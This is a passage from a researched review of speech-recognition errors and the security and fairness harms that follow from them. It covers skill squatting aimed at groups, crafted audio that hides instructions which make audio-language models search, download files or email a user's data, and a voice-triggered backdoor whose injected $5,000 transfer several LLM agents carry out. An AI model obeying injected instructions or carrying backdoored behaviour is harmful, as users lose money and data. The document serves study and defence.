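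The p-values may also be too small. The paper reports a p-value of about one in a billion for the gap in accuracy between women and men. That matches a calculation that treats all 188 words from each speaker as independent, but a person who mumbles one word probably mumbles others. The researchers should have treated the 60 people, rather than the thousands of recordings, as the sample.

Heal/He'll captured 96.4% of requests from 30 speakers in the ordinary squatting test, but only 44.4% from men and 34.9% from other speakers in the gender test. The choice of speakers can't fully explain the drop, because capturing 96.4% from half the speakers would mean capturing at least 48% overall. Something else probably changed, perhaps Alexa's model or the skills available during the test. If capture rates can change this much between tests, an attacker can't rely on a small difference between groups.

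Still, chance is unlikely to explain all of the differences. Many are large, and far more than one of the 23 tests was significant. Some of Alexa's errors in 2018 probably affected one group more than others, but it is much less certain that errors on these particular words would affect the same groups among new speakers.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of spear squatting on Alexa+ or any other current system. *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) says that attackers can aim skill squatting at particular groups, but it cites earlier research for this. The newer studies of accent and ethnicity show that error rates still differ between groups, but they don't show whether the same wrong name recurs within one group.

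The first part of the experiment would be fairly easy to repeat because the recordings still exist. Researchers could also divide the 60 speakers into random groups of ten and count how many words appear to be misrecognized for only one group. If random groups produced about 11 such words, the original regional count would be weak evidence of regional differences. A convincing test of the attack itself would need new speakers, many more per region, and complete requests instead of single words.

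An attacker who plays altered sound or tampers with a model can go further than spear squatting by creating errors for people of one gender or one specific person.

### Discrimination without an attacker

Many researchers see unequal error first as discrimination. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, defines "social bias" as systematic and unfair discrimination based on characteristics such as race, gender, accent or disability. Its examples include automatically scored job interviews, where a commercial recogniser transcribed second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers. They also include medical dictation, where recognisers make more errors with accented speech and errors can include wrong drug names and doses. Such errors can lead to a lost job or a wrong dose even when nobody attacks the system.

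Other harms don't appear in transcripts. Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Most felt that voice technology didn't account for their cultural background and that they constantly had to adjust to make it work. They described switching to another way of speaking, exaggerating their pronunciation and controlling their frustration. Many recognised that companies had not designed the systems for them, but still took the failures as a sign of their own inadequacy.

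The researchers recruited participants through flyers, advertisements and word of mouth, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common these experiences are. But other research supports its findings. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) cites an experiment with 108 people in which a voice assistant's frequent errors lowered Black participants' self-esteem but not white participants'. The paper concludes that recognising different ways of speaking is a matter of equity and that laws should require it.

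There is a strong case for addressing discrimination before spear squatting. Researchers have repeatedly measured unequal error rates on many recognisers, and users describe the effects on their lives. The evidence for spear squatting comes from one small experiment from 2018, and no victim is known. If a company had money to address only one of these problems, the evidence would favour making the recogniser work for more people.

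Equal error rates would not remove the security risk. Even if Amazon had raised Alexa's accuracy for men to match its accuracy for women, a skill named Rap could still have captured almost every request from women for the skill Rip. To find such errors, a company has to identify the most common wrong word for each group separately, which an ordinary fairness report doesn't do.

A security team could easily overlook the people who get the worst service. For someone with severe dysarthria, a recogniser may get more than half the words wrong without repeating any error often enough for an attacker to use. A company that ranked errors by how easily an attacker could exploit them might put this person's errors last, even though they make the service unusable. Alsayegh and Masood's results don't show how scattered these speakers' errors are.

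A security fix can also leave the recognition error in place. If Amazon refuses to let anyone register Rap because it sounds too much like Rip, a thief can no longer capture the requests, but Alexa may still fail to open Rip for women who ask for it. Some defences could make the service worse for people it often mishears. If a bank's assistant rejects any request it recognises with low confidence, it will probably reject more requests from people with accents or speech disabilities.

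The harms that Liang and Wassink describe could also help an attacker. People who are used to blaming their own speech for errors may be slower to suspect that someone has diverted their request, and less likely to report it. Nobody seems to have tested this. Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, interviewed 16 multicultural users and recommended that assistants direct blame for errors away from users. They proposed this to reduce psychological harm, but an assistant that says "I may have misheard you" might also prompt some users to check which skill has opened.

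## Errors produced by crafted audio or a tampered model

Spear squatting depends on errors a recogniser already makes. An attacker who can alter the sound, or the recogniser itself, can create new errors. Crafted audio is sound altered to make a model produce something other than what a person hears. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model, and it appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

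There is a mathematical argument that a model which makes mistakes in random noise probably also makes mistakes on inputs very close to ones it handles correctly, where an attacker can look for them. Without this connection, a recogniser that fails on deliberately crafted audio might still serve ordinary users well, and the attacks would reveal little about everyday misrecognition.

### How far away the nearest error is

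*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "frog". A computer stores a picture or a recording as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Random noise moves the point in a random direction, while an attacker looks for the shortest move that produces a wrong answer.

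Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall. The noise is Gaussian, which means that it changes each number independently, by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the model gets a fraction p of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the clean original to the nearest error is

d = −s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. This is negative when p is below one half, so the minus sign makes the distance positive. The formula works because only movement straight towards the wall matters, and the noise in any single direction follows a bell curve of width s. If 1% of noisy copies cross the wall, the wall is 2.33 × s away.

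| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28s |
| 1% | 2.33s |
| 0.1% | 3.09s |
| One in a million | 4.75s |
| One in a trillion | 7.03s |

If the error rate fell from 1% to one in a million, users would see 10,000 times fewer errors, but an attacker would need a change only about twice as large to cause one.

That change can still be tiny compared with the noise, because most random noise runs along the wall. With n numbers in the list, a typical noisy copy lies about s√n from the original. Ford and colleagues use small colour pictures made of 3,072 numbers, with s = 0.1, as an example. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, but if the model gets 1% of such copies wrong, the nearest error is only 0.23 away. Recognisers usually receive one second of speech as 16,000 numbers. If the same relation held there, the nearest error would be about 54 times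 closer than a typical noisy copy, and the attacker's change would have about 1/3,000 of the noise's energy.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the error rate under random noise from the size of the smallest successful change. If that change has size 3s and the boundary is flat, noise of size s causes an error about 0.13% of the time. If it has size 6s, the rate is about one in a billion, too low for users to notice. So the smaller the change an attack needs, the stronger the evidence that ordinary noise will also cause errors.

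### How well the relation holds

The formula is only an approximation for neural networks because their boundaries are curved. It also assumes that noise leaves the right answer unchanged and that the noise is Gaussian, but sounds like a slammed door or a second speaker are not Gaussian. Distance in this space also doesn't reliably indicate what people hear, because a loud sound can mask one change while a smaller one remains audible.

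Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the distance the formula predicts for most of the photographs they tried. The classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the researchers accepted any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024, which the classifier labeled "indri", a kind of lemur. An attacker who wants a particular error may therefore need a much larger change than one who will accept any error.

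A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. If a fraction p of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender. The theorem applies to noisy inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that a clean recording has an error nearby.

Ford and colleagues also found an exception. A classifier of handwritten digits that was trained to resist small malicious changes did resist them, but it became worse in ordinary noise. In one test with Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a normally trained model. On photographs, training against attacks improved accuracy in noise but reduced it in other conditions, such as very low contrast, where it fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. A speech company that hardened its recogniser against attacks might similarly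 make it worse for some ordinary users, and would have to test for that.

Ford and colleagues did not test speech. A recogniser returns a sentence instead of a label, so the result depends on what counts as an error. Recognisers often get some word wrong in noise, so by the same reasoning crafted audio can easily change some word. But an attacker usually wants a particular sentence, such as "unlock the front door", which noise might produce once in a trillion recordings or never. If it were once in a trillion, the distance to the nearest recording that produces it would still be only about three times the distance to an error that occurs 1% of the time. Nobody can measure probabilities that small by playing recordings, so this reasoning is a reason to test for such attacks but can't replace the tests.

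If security depends on what an attacker can reach and gain, Ford and colleagues go too far when they write that errors on corrupted images "already imply that our models are not secure". A small change that causes an error is useless to an attacker who can't find it, deliver it to the victim's device or make the device do anything valuable. The experiments on speech models differ mainly in their assumptions about how the attacker solves these problems.

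### Instructions hidden in a recording

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reports one of the broadest tests of crafted audio. The models attacked take sound directly, without a separate transcript. In the threat model, a user gives an assistant a recording and a request, such as "summarise this meeting". The attacker has altered the recording beforehand but can't hear or change the request.

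The attacker also has the model's weights, the numbers set during training. This is realistic for many models because their developers publish the weights. The altered recording could be a video, a song or one participant's voice in an online meeting. Some agents fetch audio from web pages or messages by themselves, so a user wouldn't have to choose the file.

The researchers tested whether altered recordings could make 13 models give ten responses chosen by the attacker. In these responses, the model claimed it couldn't hear, refused a harmless request, repeated false information, offered a malicious link or adopted a different identity. The researchers tested each recording with 100 requests that they had not used to prepare it. Averaged over the models, each of the five kinds of misbehaviour occurred in 84% to 94% of trials.

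Three of the models could also use software tools. The table shows how often they carried out an action the user hadn't requested. A range means Chen and colleagues tried two wordings of the hidden instruction.

| Unauthorized action | Ultravox v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar, then send an email | 95% | 83% | 59% |

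Voxtral Mini did better on the last task because it often prompted the user to confirm before sending the email. Even inconsistent prompts stopped many attacks without making the model better at interpreting audio.

Chen and colleagues also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to make sensitive searches, download malicious files and email out a user's information. They reported the weaknesses to both companies. They had prepared these recordings on their own computers, so keeping a commercial model's weights secret may offer little protection if the company has published a closely related model.

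The altered recordings sound as though they were recorded in an echoing room. They were close to the originals by standard measures of sound quality, but Chen and colleagues used versions of the originals with a natural echo for that comparison. A listener who knew the original might notice the echo, but few people would suspect an attack because of it.

A model's resistance to the attack doesn't seem to depend on how well it understands ordinary speech. Only 15% to 42% of attempts on SpeechGPT produced the intended misbehaviour, while the other twelve models averaged over 90%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to SpeechGPT's coarse representation of sound. It converts audio into a vocabulary of just 1,000 units, compared with more than 16,300 for two similar models, so an attacker has fewer small changes to choose from.

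The attack also resembles text prompt injection, which works even when the model reads every word correctly. With audio, however, a person who checks the recording may hear only music.

### Sounds played in the room

Altering a file is easier than playing a sound that still works after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) report that such sounds can affect other people using an audio model nearby. In attacks on models such as Qwen2-Audio, they triggered the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" and an instruction to change a calendar event. Playing background noise during ordinary conversations also made the model's answers significantly worse.

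A visitor could speak commands to an assistant that obeys any voice, so crafted audio mainly helps an attacker when the owner is in the room and would object to a spoken command, or when a broadcast could reach many devices at once.

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech must also add the sound before knowing what the person will say. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, reduced this problem by having a language model predict the next words. In its strongest configuration, their attack raised Wav2Vec 2.0's word error rate on read audiobooks from 2.05% to 35.63%. The added sound had a hundredth of the energy of the speech, so it was too quiet to drown out the speaker. The attack took an average of 0.6 seconds to prepare three seconds of sound.

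This attack makes the transcript wrong, but the attacker doesn't control which wrong words appear. It could stop someone from using a voice service, which would threaten availability, but it couldn't reliably send their money to a particular account. People might also want to use the technique to keep nearby devices from transcribing them. In the main test, Xie and colleagues added the sound to existing recordings in software, so its effect in a real room could be weaker.

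### Aiming at an accent or a gender

Speakers with some accents already get worse transcripts than others, and crafted audio can widen that gap. *ACES* (Parekh, 2026) searched a Wav2Vec2 model for patterns of activity that distinguish accents, then altered recordings to disturb those patterns. The changes had about a millionth of the energy of the speech, too little for a person to hear. The table shows word error rates for 100 recordings per accent. "Ordinary attack" refers to alterations meant only to cause errors, and "random direction" refers to alterations that also disturbed arbitrary patterns of activity.

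| Accent | No attack | Ordinary attack | Random direction | Accent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 19.4% | 28.4% | 23.2% | 24.5% |
| African | 27.1% | 38.0% | 34.3% | 34.2% |
| Bermudian | 30.9% | 46.4% | 42.6% | 44.9% |
| Singaporean | 31.9% | 43.6% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| Welsh | 39.4% | 52.9% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Malaysian | 39.8% | 58.1% | 51.1% | 52.6% |
| Indian | 40.7% | 56.7% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
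| Gap between highest and lowest | 21.3 points | 29.7 points | 30.9 points | 31.8 points |

The accent-directed attack widened the gap by 10.5 points and a random direction widened it by 9.6, so knowledge of accents added only 0.9 points. Parekh used one model and one random seed, and another random direction might have given a different result.

Some evidence suggests that the small advantage is real. The accent direction did more damage than the random one for six of the seven accents. When Parekh shuffled the accent labels and searched for patterns again, the advantage disappeared. With a change five times as large, the difference between the two gaps grew to 4.8 points. Even so, the ordinary attack would have harmed speakers with Indian accents slightly more than the accent direction, which mostly spared American speakers some of the damage.

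The ordinary attack is more informative about natural errors. It used no information about accents, yet it did the most damage to Malaysian and Indian speakers, who already had the highest error rates, and the least to Americans, who had the lowest. This roughly fits Ford and colleagues' relation if speakers with more natural errors are closer to the boundary. The result suggests that speakers whom a system recognizes less accurately can also be more vulnerable to attack, but seven groups are too few to establish a rule, and Parekh did not control for recording conditions.

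When Parekh weakened the patterns carrying accent information inside the model, the average error rate on unaltered recordings rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between accents grew from 21.3 to 21.7 points. The recogniser seems to use much of the same information to identify both accents and words.

Researchers can target gender much more precisely. A universal attack uses one prepared sound for every recording, so the attacker doesn't need to know what anyone will say. One such attack from 2025 silenced 92.2% of women's recordings and 14.7% of men's. If a service received equal numbers of recordings from women and men, women's would make up about 86% of those silenced. This attack was about as precise as the best gender-specific squatting on Alexa, but it reached nearly all of its targets, whereas the squatting reached about half.

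The attack that silences women's recordings exploits differences the model can detect between voices. It doesn't rely on natural errors, because a recogniser that normally ignored nine women in ten would be useless. A recogniser could have equal error rates for men and women and still be vulnerable. The attack would also be hard to notice from outside the system, since a request that produces no text looks much like a microphone fault.

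### One person's voice as the trigger

Spear squatting and the attacks on accent and gender target groups of people. *You Are the Trigger* describes an attack that targets one person without tampering with their microphone or recordings of their requests. The attacker must be able to retrain the recogniser before others install it, as a dishonest supplier or employee might be. The attacker also needs some of the victim's speech, and two minutes of real recordings were enough.

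The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The tampered models were supposed to transcribe everyone else normally but write "I am hacked" whenever she spoke. The researchers tested them on real clips from recording sessions they had not used in training.

| Model | Dench's clips that set off the backdoor | Other celebrities' clips that did |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% |
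| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% |

The two Qwen models, which are language models that accept audio, would have been easier to catch. On a separate collection of ordinary speech, they output the attacker's phrase for 26.1% and 19.5% of recordings. Whisper-medium never did so on that collection, but its word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, an increase that a company would probably notice if it compared the tampered model with the original. The tampered Parakeet was harder to distinguish from its original because its error rate rose only from 9.2% to 10.3%.

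Dench's voice was also an unusually good trigger. On Whisper-medium, the backdoor responded to 67.7% of clips from Michael Sheen, 61.5% from Ryan Gosling, 53.2% from Naomi Watts and 49.9% from Dev Patel. The results varied widely between training runs, so an attacker couldn't be confident what rate to expect for a new victim, though this matters less if one activation is enough to move money.

People who sound like the victim sometimes set off the backdoor by accident. On Whisper-medium, 10.9% of clips from the 16 voices most similar to Watts's triggered the backdoor aimed at Watts. The one aimed at Sheen produced almost no false alarms. In a test of people with Dench's accent, a larger Whisper model produced 22 false alarms, all from the same two speakers. To those two people, an attack on somebody else would have looked like a recogniser that was bad at understanding them.

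Noise and echo reduced the success rate for Dench only to between 81% and 84%. Restricting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced it to 53.2% on average, but the results varied so much between runs that the average means little.

### From a false transcript to a bank transfer

The researchers then changed the hidden behaviour to a more harmful one. When Dench spoke, the tampered recogniser ended her transcript with an added instruction to transfer $5,000. They gave the transcript to a language model agent as its user's message. The agent had access to a simulated bank, so no real money moved.

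Whisper-medium inserted the instruction in 93.2% of Dench's clips and 1.7% of other people's. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B inserted it in 77.4% and 3.3%, respectively. The next table shows how often each agent made the transfer after receiving a transcript containing the instruction.

| Agent | Transcript from Whisper-medium | Transcript from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
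| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

These percentages exclude clips where the recogniser failed to insert the instruction. With Whisper-medium, multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives a rough overall rate of 45% for Haiku and 77% for Opus. The paper's abstract reports insertion in 96.9% of transcripts and transfers in up to 87.5% of cases, which differs somewhat from its detailed results.

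No one had tampered with the agents, and newer ones may be less likely to make an unexpected payment. But an agent that works only from a transcript has little basis for rejecting a sentence that appears to come from its user. The speaker could easily spot the false instruction if the service displayed the transcript before acting on it.

Another version would be harder to spot. The researchers trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing "not". The tampered model did this in 35.0% of the clips where such a change was possible, while the original model did it in 3.4%, presumably through ordinary errors. The tampering also raised error rates on two collections of other speech to about 20%. Still, "do send it" in place of "do not send it" looks exactly like a natural deletion, so somebody investigating a single transcript couldn't tell whether the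 error was an accident or an attack.

### Removing a backdoor

Training the tampered model further on clean recordings was the most effective defence tested. The table shows how often the backdoor still responded to the target after this training, for two targets and three collections of clean speech.

| Model and target | Before | Speeches (VoxPopuli) | Celebrity clips without the target | Celebrity clips including the target |
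|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

For Whisper-medium, nearly any retraining removed the backdoor, even when the defender didn't know whose voice was the trigger. A company that adapts Whisper to its own vocabulary may therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, but installing the model as supplied would leave it in place. The Qwen model is more worrying because only training that included Watts's own voice reliably removed the backdoor, and a defender would normally have no way of knowing that she was the target.

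Two methods of disguising the speaker's voice before recognition also worked at first, reducing the attack's success rate to 12.9% or less. But when the attacker prepared for disguised voices, the rate returned to between 52.6% and 99.1%. A defender should therefore assume that the attacker knows about this defence.

Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to find a well-made backdoor of this kind, because the model behaves normally for nearly everyone. Even if testers checked each accent or ethnic group separately, one person's results would barely affect the group's average.

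### What each attack needs

The attacks differ more in the access they require than in their success rates. The table includes skill squatting for comparison.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who is affected | Does it depend on natural errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill squatting | Ordinary use of the recogniser, and a registry that accepts the name | Anyone who asks for the target skill and is misheard | Entirely |
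| Widening the accent gap | The model's internals and the complete recording | All speakers, some more than others | Partly |
| Disrupting live speech | A copy of the recogniser, and a way to hear the speaker and add sound | Whoever is speaking | Perhaps partly |
| Silencing one gender | A prepared sound and a way to add it to recordings | Mostly women, in the 2025 test | No |
| Hiding instructions in a recording | The weights of the model or a close relative, and a recording the victim will use | Anyone who gives it to the assistant | Not clearly |
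| Speaker-activated backdoor | A chance to retrain the model, and the victim's voice | One person and a few who sound similar | No |

The accent and live attacks are the most clearly related to ordinary recognition errors because they only need the recogniser to get something wrong. Making a recogniser more reliable in noise should make these attacks harder, though perhaps only slowly if Ford and colleagues' relation holds for speech. It would help much less against a hidden instruction that a model obeys, and not at all against a backdoor, because the attacker put that error there. A model with a backdoor could have a word error rate of zero for everyone except the victim.

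Skill squatting requires the least access but gives the attacker the least choice, because it only works with names that people already reach by mistake. With crafted audio, the attacker can choose the instruction, provided that the altered sound reaches the right device. A backdoor lets the attacker choose both the victim and the instruction, but it requires control over a model's training, which few criminals have. An attacker with that much access could probably harm the company in other ways too. The danger is greater for models that many companies download from the same public source, because one tampered copy could reach people who have never dealt with the attacker.

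## What happens when software acts on a wrong transcript

The backdoor for Judi Dench's voice could be used to move money only because a bank's software agent acted on the recogniser's transcript. Ordinary misrecognitions reach the same kind of software, so the damage depends on what that software is allowed to do and whether anyone notices the error in time. Such errors have already caused some damage without an attacker.

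### A private conversation sent to a contact

An Oregon family found out in May 2018 that their Echo had sent a private conversation to one of their contacts, after one of the husband's employees in Seattle received the recordings. The employee thought someone had hacked the device, according to ABC13's *Amazon* (2018).

Amazon gave a different explanation, which Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*, quotes in full:

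1. The Echo woke up because a word in the background conversation sounded like "Alexa".
2. It interpreted the conversation that followed as a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched something in the conversation to a name in the customer's contact list.
4. It asked aloud whether that name was right, and interpreted more of the conversation as "right".

If Amazon's account is correct, the Echo made four recognition errors in a row. It checked with the user twice, but it used the same recogniser to hear the answers and mistook conversation in the room for both. The family seems not to have noticed either question. A spoken confirmation gives little protection if the cause of the first error is still present when the device asks for it.

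Amazon called the problem "very, very rare", and four consecutive errors do sound unlikely. But an unlikely event can still happen often when there are enough devices. Suppose that 100 million devices each wake by mistake once a day, and that each of the next three errors follows one time in 100 (all these figures are invented). Then 100 families a day would have a conversation sent to someone they know:

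100,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 100 a day

The real rates are probably much lower, or far more people would have complained.

The errors did harm because the Echo could send a recording to anyone in the contact list with only a spoken "right" as confirmation. Too much authority can cause trouble even when the recogniser makes no mistake. Kumar and colleagues mention a San Diego news report about a girl who had used an Echo to buy a dollhouse. The broadcast caused smart speakers in viewers' homes to buy dollhouses too. Those speakers apparently recognised the words correctly but treated a voice on television as their owner's.

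### How often speakers wake by mistake

The first error in Amazon's account, a false activation, is the easiest to study. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. They played 24-hour samples of television shows, news and other speech twice each, and logged every activation with light sensors on the speakers' indicator lights. They replayed each suspicious passage ten times. Two reviewers then discarded every case where someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

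The table shows the results for twelve samples of English television, news and read speech. The last column is the total divided by twelve.

| Wake word | False activations | Per 24 hours of audio |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 16.4 |
| Alexa | 99 | 8.3 |
| Computer | 77 | 6.4 |
| Amazon | 57 | 4.8 |
| Echo | 43 | 3.6 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 16 | 1.3 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 0.7 |

Many of the errors involved words that sound like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Recordings of environmental noise did not activate any of the speakers.

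Few homes have speech playing all day, so these rates are probably higher than most owners would see. A thirteenth sample, of real dinner parties, is closer to ordinary life and contains less speech. "Alexa" and "Hey Siri" each had one false activation in that sample, Google's wake words had seven, and "Amazon" had ten.

When a device wakes by mistake, the company's servers check for the wake word again with a more powerful recogniser. If the server rejects it, an Echo stops after uploading only a second or two of sound. If the server also accepts it, the upload can last ten seconds or more. For most wake words, about half the false activations also got past the server, but Microsoft's server stopped all but 8 of Cortana's 197 false activations. Cortana woke by mistake about twice as often as Alexa but probably sent far fewer long recordings.

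Schönherr and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of an early Echo and found that it normally woke when its wake-word detector gave a score above 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call, so false activations are probably more common then.

The number of false activations was about the same for male and female voices but differed by language. When the researchers played the same episodes of a comedy in English and German, the wake word "Computer" had nine false activations in English and one in German. "Am Sonntag", German for "on Sunday" and a common phrase in weather forecasts, could wake a speaker whose wake word was "Amazon".

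The exact counts are uncertain. The 2020 paper came with a public collection of more than 1,000 verified triggers, but the journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), describes a collection of more than 350. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues studied the same privacy risk in *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020) and replaced their preliminary findings after improving their analysis. Manufacturers have also changed their devices since 2020, so the table is better evidence that false activations happen than of how often they happen now.

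### Could someone wake a speaker on purpose?

An attacker could find many of these errors in advance. About three quarters of the false activations on Amazon and Google speakers recurred in at least four of ten replays. Schönherr and colleagues also searched a pronouncing dictionary for words and short phrases that sound like a wake word, and had a synthetic voice say them. They found new false activations for every speaker they tested.

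Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. *LeakyPick* (2020) lists 89 words that reliably woke an Echo Dot. Even in a simple phonetic spelling, 52 of them differed from "Alexa" by at least three letters. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) describes FakeWake, a 2021 project that generated "fuzzy words" that fool wake-word detectors. In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), a computer search produced false wake words for every commercial assistant tested. The best ones woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time, and Samsung's Bixby 70% of the time.

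The 2023 survey also notes that people might mistake these words for the real wake word, in which case an attacker would gain little over saying "Alexa". Words that sound very different would be more useful, because an attacker could hide them in a video or a broadcast without making listeners suspicious. Schönherr and colleagues cite a 2015 paper in which "cocaine noodles" woke Google's assistant on a phone in place of "OK Google". According to the paper, an attacker could then have the phone send a text message, call a number or open a website.

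All of this only wakes the device. The attacker must then get the recogniser to accept a command, and people in the room may stop it if they can hear and understand it.

### Disclosure that nobody sought

Strangers can hear an accidental recording even if nobody tried to obtain it. Manufacturers' employees transcribed and checked recordings that smart speakers had made after activating by mistake, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2020), where several of Schönherr's team worked. When journalists revealed in 2019 that employees listened to customers, the public reaction led many companies to pause the practice.

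Customers also sued over conversations recorded after false activations. Apple agreed in January 2025 to pay $95 million to settle a class action over Siri, and Google agreed a year later to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and because they settled, no court decided whether the recordings broke the law.

A smart speaker is supposed to send nothing until somebody says its wake word, so every false activation that uploads speech breaches confidentiality, even if nobody was trying to get the recording. A hospital that mails a patient's file to the wrong address breaches confidentiality in the same way.

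Shirey's definition of a vulnerability requires that someone could exploit the weakness. That seems doubtful for most false activations, because the recording goes to the manufacturer, where an outsider can't easily reach it. These are privacy failures, sometimes serious ones. The weakness in the Oregon case is more likely to qualify. Someone in the family's contact list, such as a former partner, might have been able to play sounds through the television that made the Echo send them a recording. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this, but the Echo's errors did cause it to send a recording to a contact by accident.

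Whether owners would notice a false activation depends on the device. Schönherr and colleagues examined network traffic and found that speakers sent sound only while their indicator lights were on, except Xiaomi's, which seemed to upload some doubtful sounds with the light off. Owners would miss the light if they weren't looking at it. In 2020, Amazon and Google customers could also find false activations in their account history, but Apple gave its customers no access to their recordings.

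### Capturing exact names and numbers

Companies now connect voice agents to bookings, bank cards and customer records, so a single wrong letter or digit can make an agent change the wrong record. Ray and Barres (2026), in *Tau-Elicitation*, measured how reliably these agents capture exact values. In each of 200 tasks, an agent phones a simulated customer and has to ask for and save a detail missing from the customer's record, such as an email address. The customer has a synthetic voice, spells accurately when asked and corrects any wrong value the agent reads back. Ray and Barres counted a value as correct only if it matched exactly.

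An agent that did the same 200 tasks in text completed them all, so the tasks themselves were easy. The failures in the spoken version came from capturing the value incorrectly or failing to correct it.

Ray and Barres tested four configurations of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in ordinary conditions, in noise, and with interruptions. The configurations saved the right value in all three conditions for 14% to 41% of tasks. The table shows the combined success rates for seven of the ten types of value.

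| Type of value | Correct in all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Identification codes | 25% |
| Street addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Medications | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers have a fixed format, which limits the possible answers. Medications also come from a limited list, but the agents didn't have it. A pharmacy could give its agent such a list, and the agent might then do much better.

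The low score for medications matters because doctors also dictate drug names and doses. If a recogniser writes "fifty milligrams" when the doctor said "fifteen", the doctor can correct the dose when reading the note before signing it. If the doctor doesn't read it, or an agent sends the prescription directly to a pharmacy, the error could reach a patient. This would be a safety failure, like the misheard call for an ambulance.

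Two people reviewed 90 failed calls and attributed 81 of the failures to the agent. They classified 42 of these as transcription errors, 16 as logic errors, 6 as failures to detect when someone was speaking and 2 as invented values. They couldn't agree on the other 15. Transcription errors therefore account for only about half of the agent's failures, even in a test designed around listening, though some of the disputed failures may also be transcription errors.

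Agents often failed to fix wrong values even after checking them with the caller. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 got 69% of the values wrong at first. It asked the caller to check or spell 66% of its wrong values and 50% of its right ones, so its checking only weakly tracked its errors. xAI's Grok checked almost everything. Across three of the configurations, only 24% to 37% of the wrong values that an agent checked ended up right. The agents often repeated the same error or replaced it with a new one, even though the simulated customers were more attentive than most real people would be. When Ray and Barres gave the agents a fixed procedure for spelling and reading back, the share of tasks completed in all three conditions rose to between 37% and 54%.

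In ordinary conditions, the gap between an agent's best and worst of five synthetic voices was 15 to 28 percentage points. No agent checked more for its worst voice, though all of them checked more for difficult or unfamiliar values. Five synthetic voices can't represent five groups of people, and Ray and Barres warn against using their results that way. But an agent that doesn't check more when it recognises a voice less accurately could add to the disadvantage of people whose words recognisers already get wrong.

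A payment often needs a name, an account number and an amount, so there are several chances to get something wrong. In calls with three values, the agents got 75% of the individual values right but all three right in only 53% of calls. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 42%:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42

### Failures with other causes

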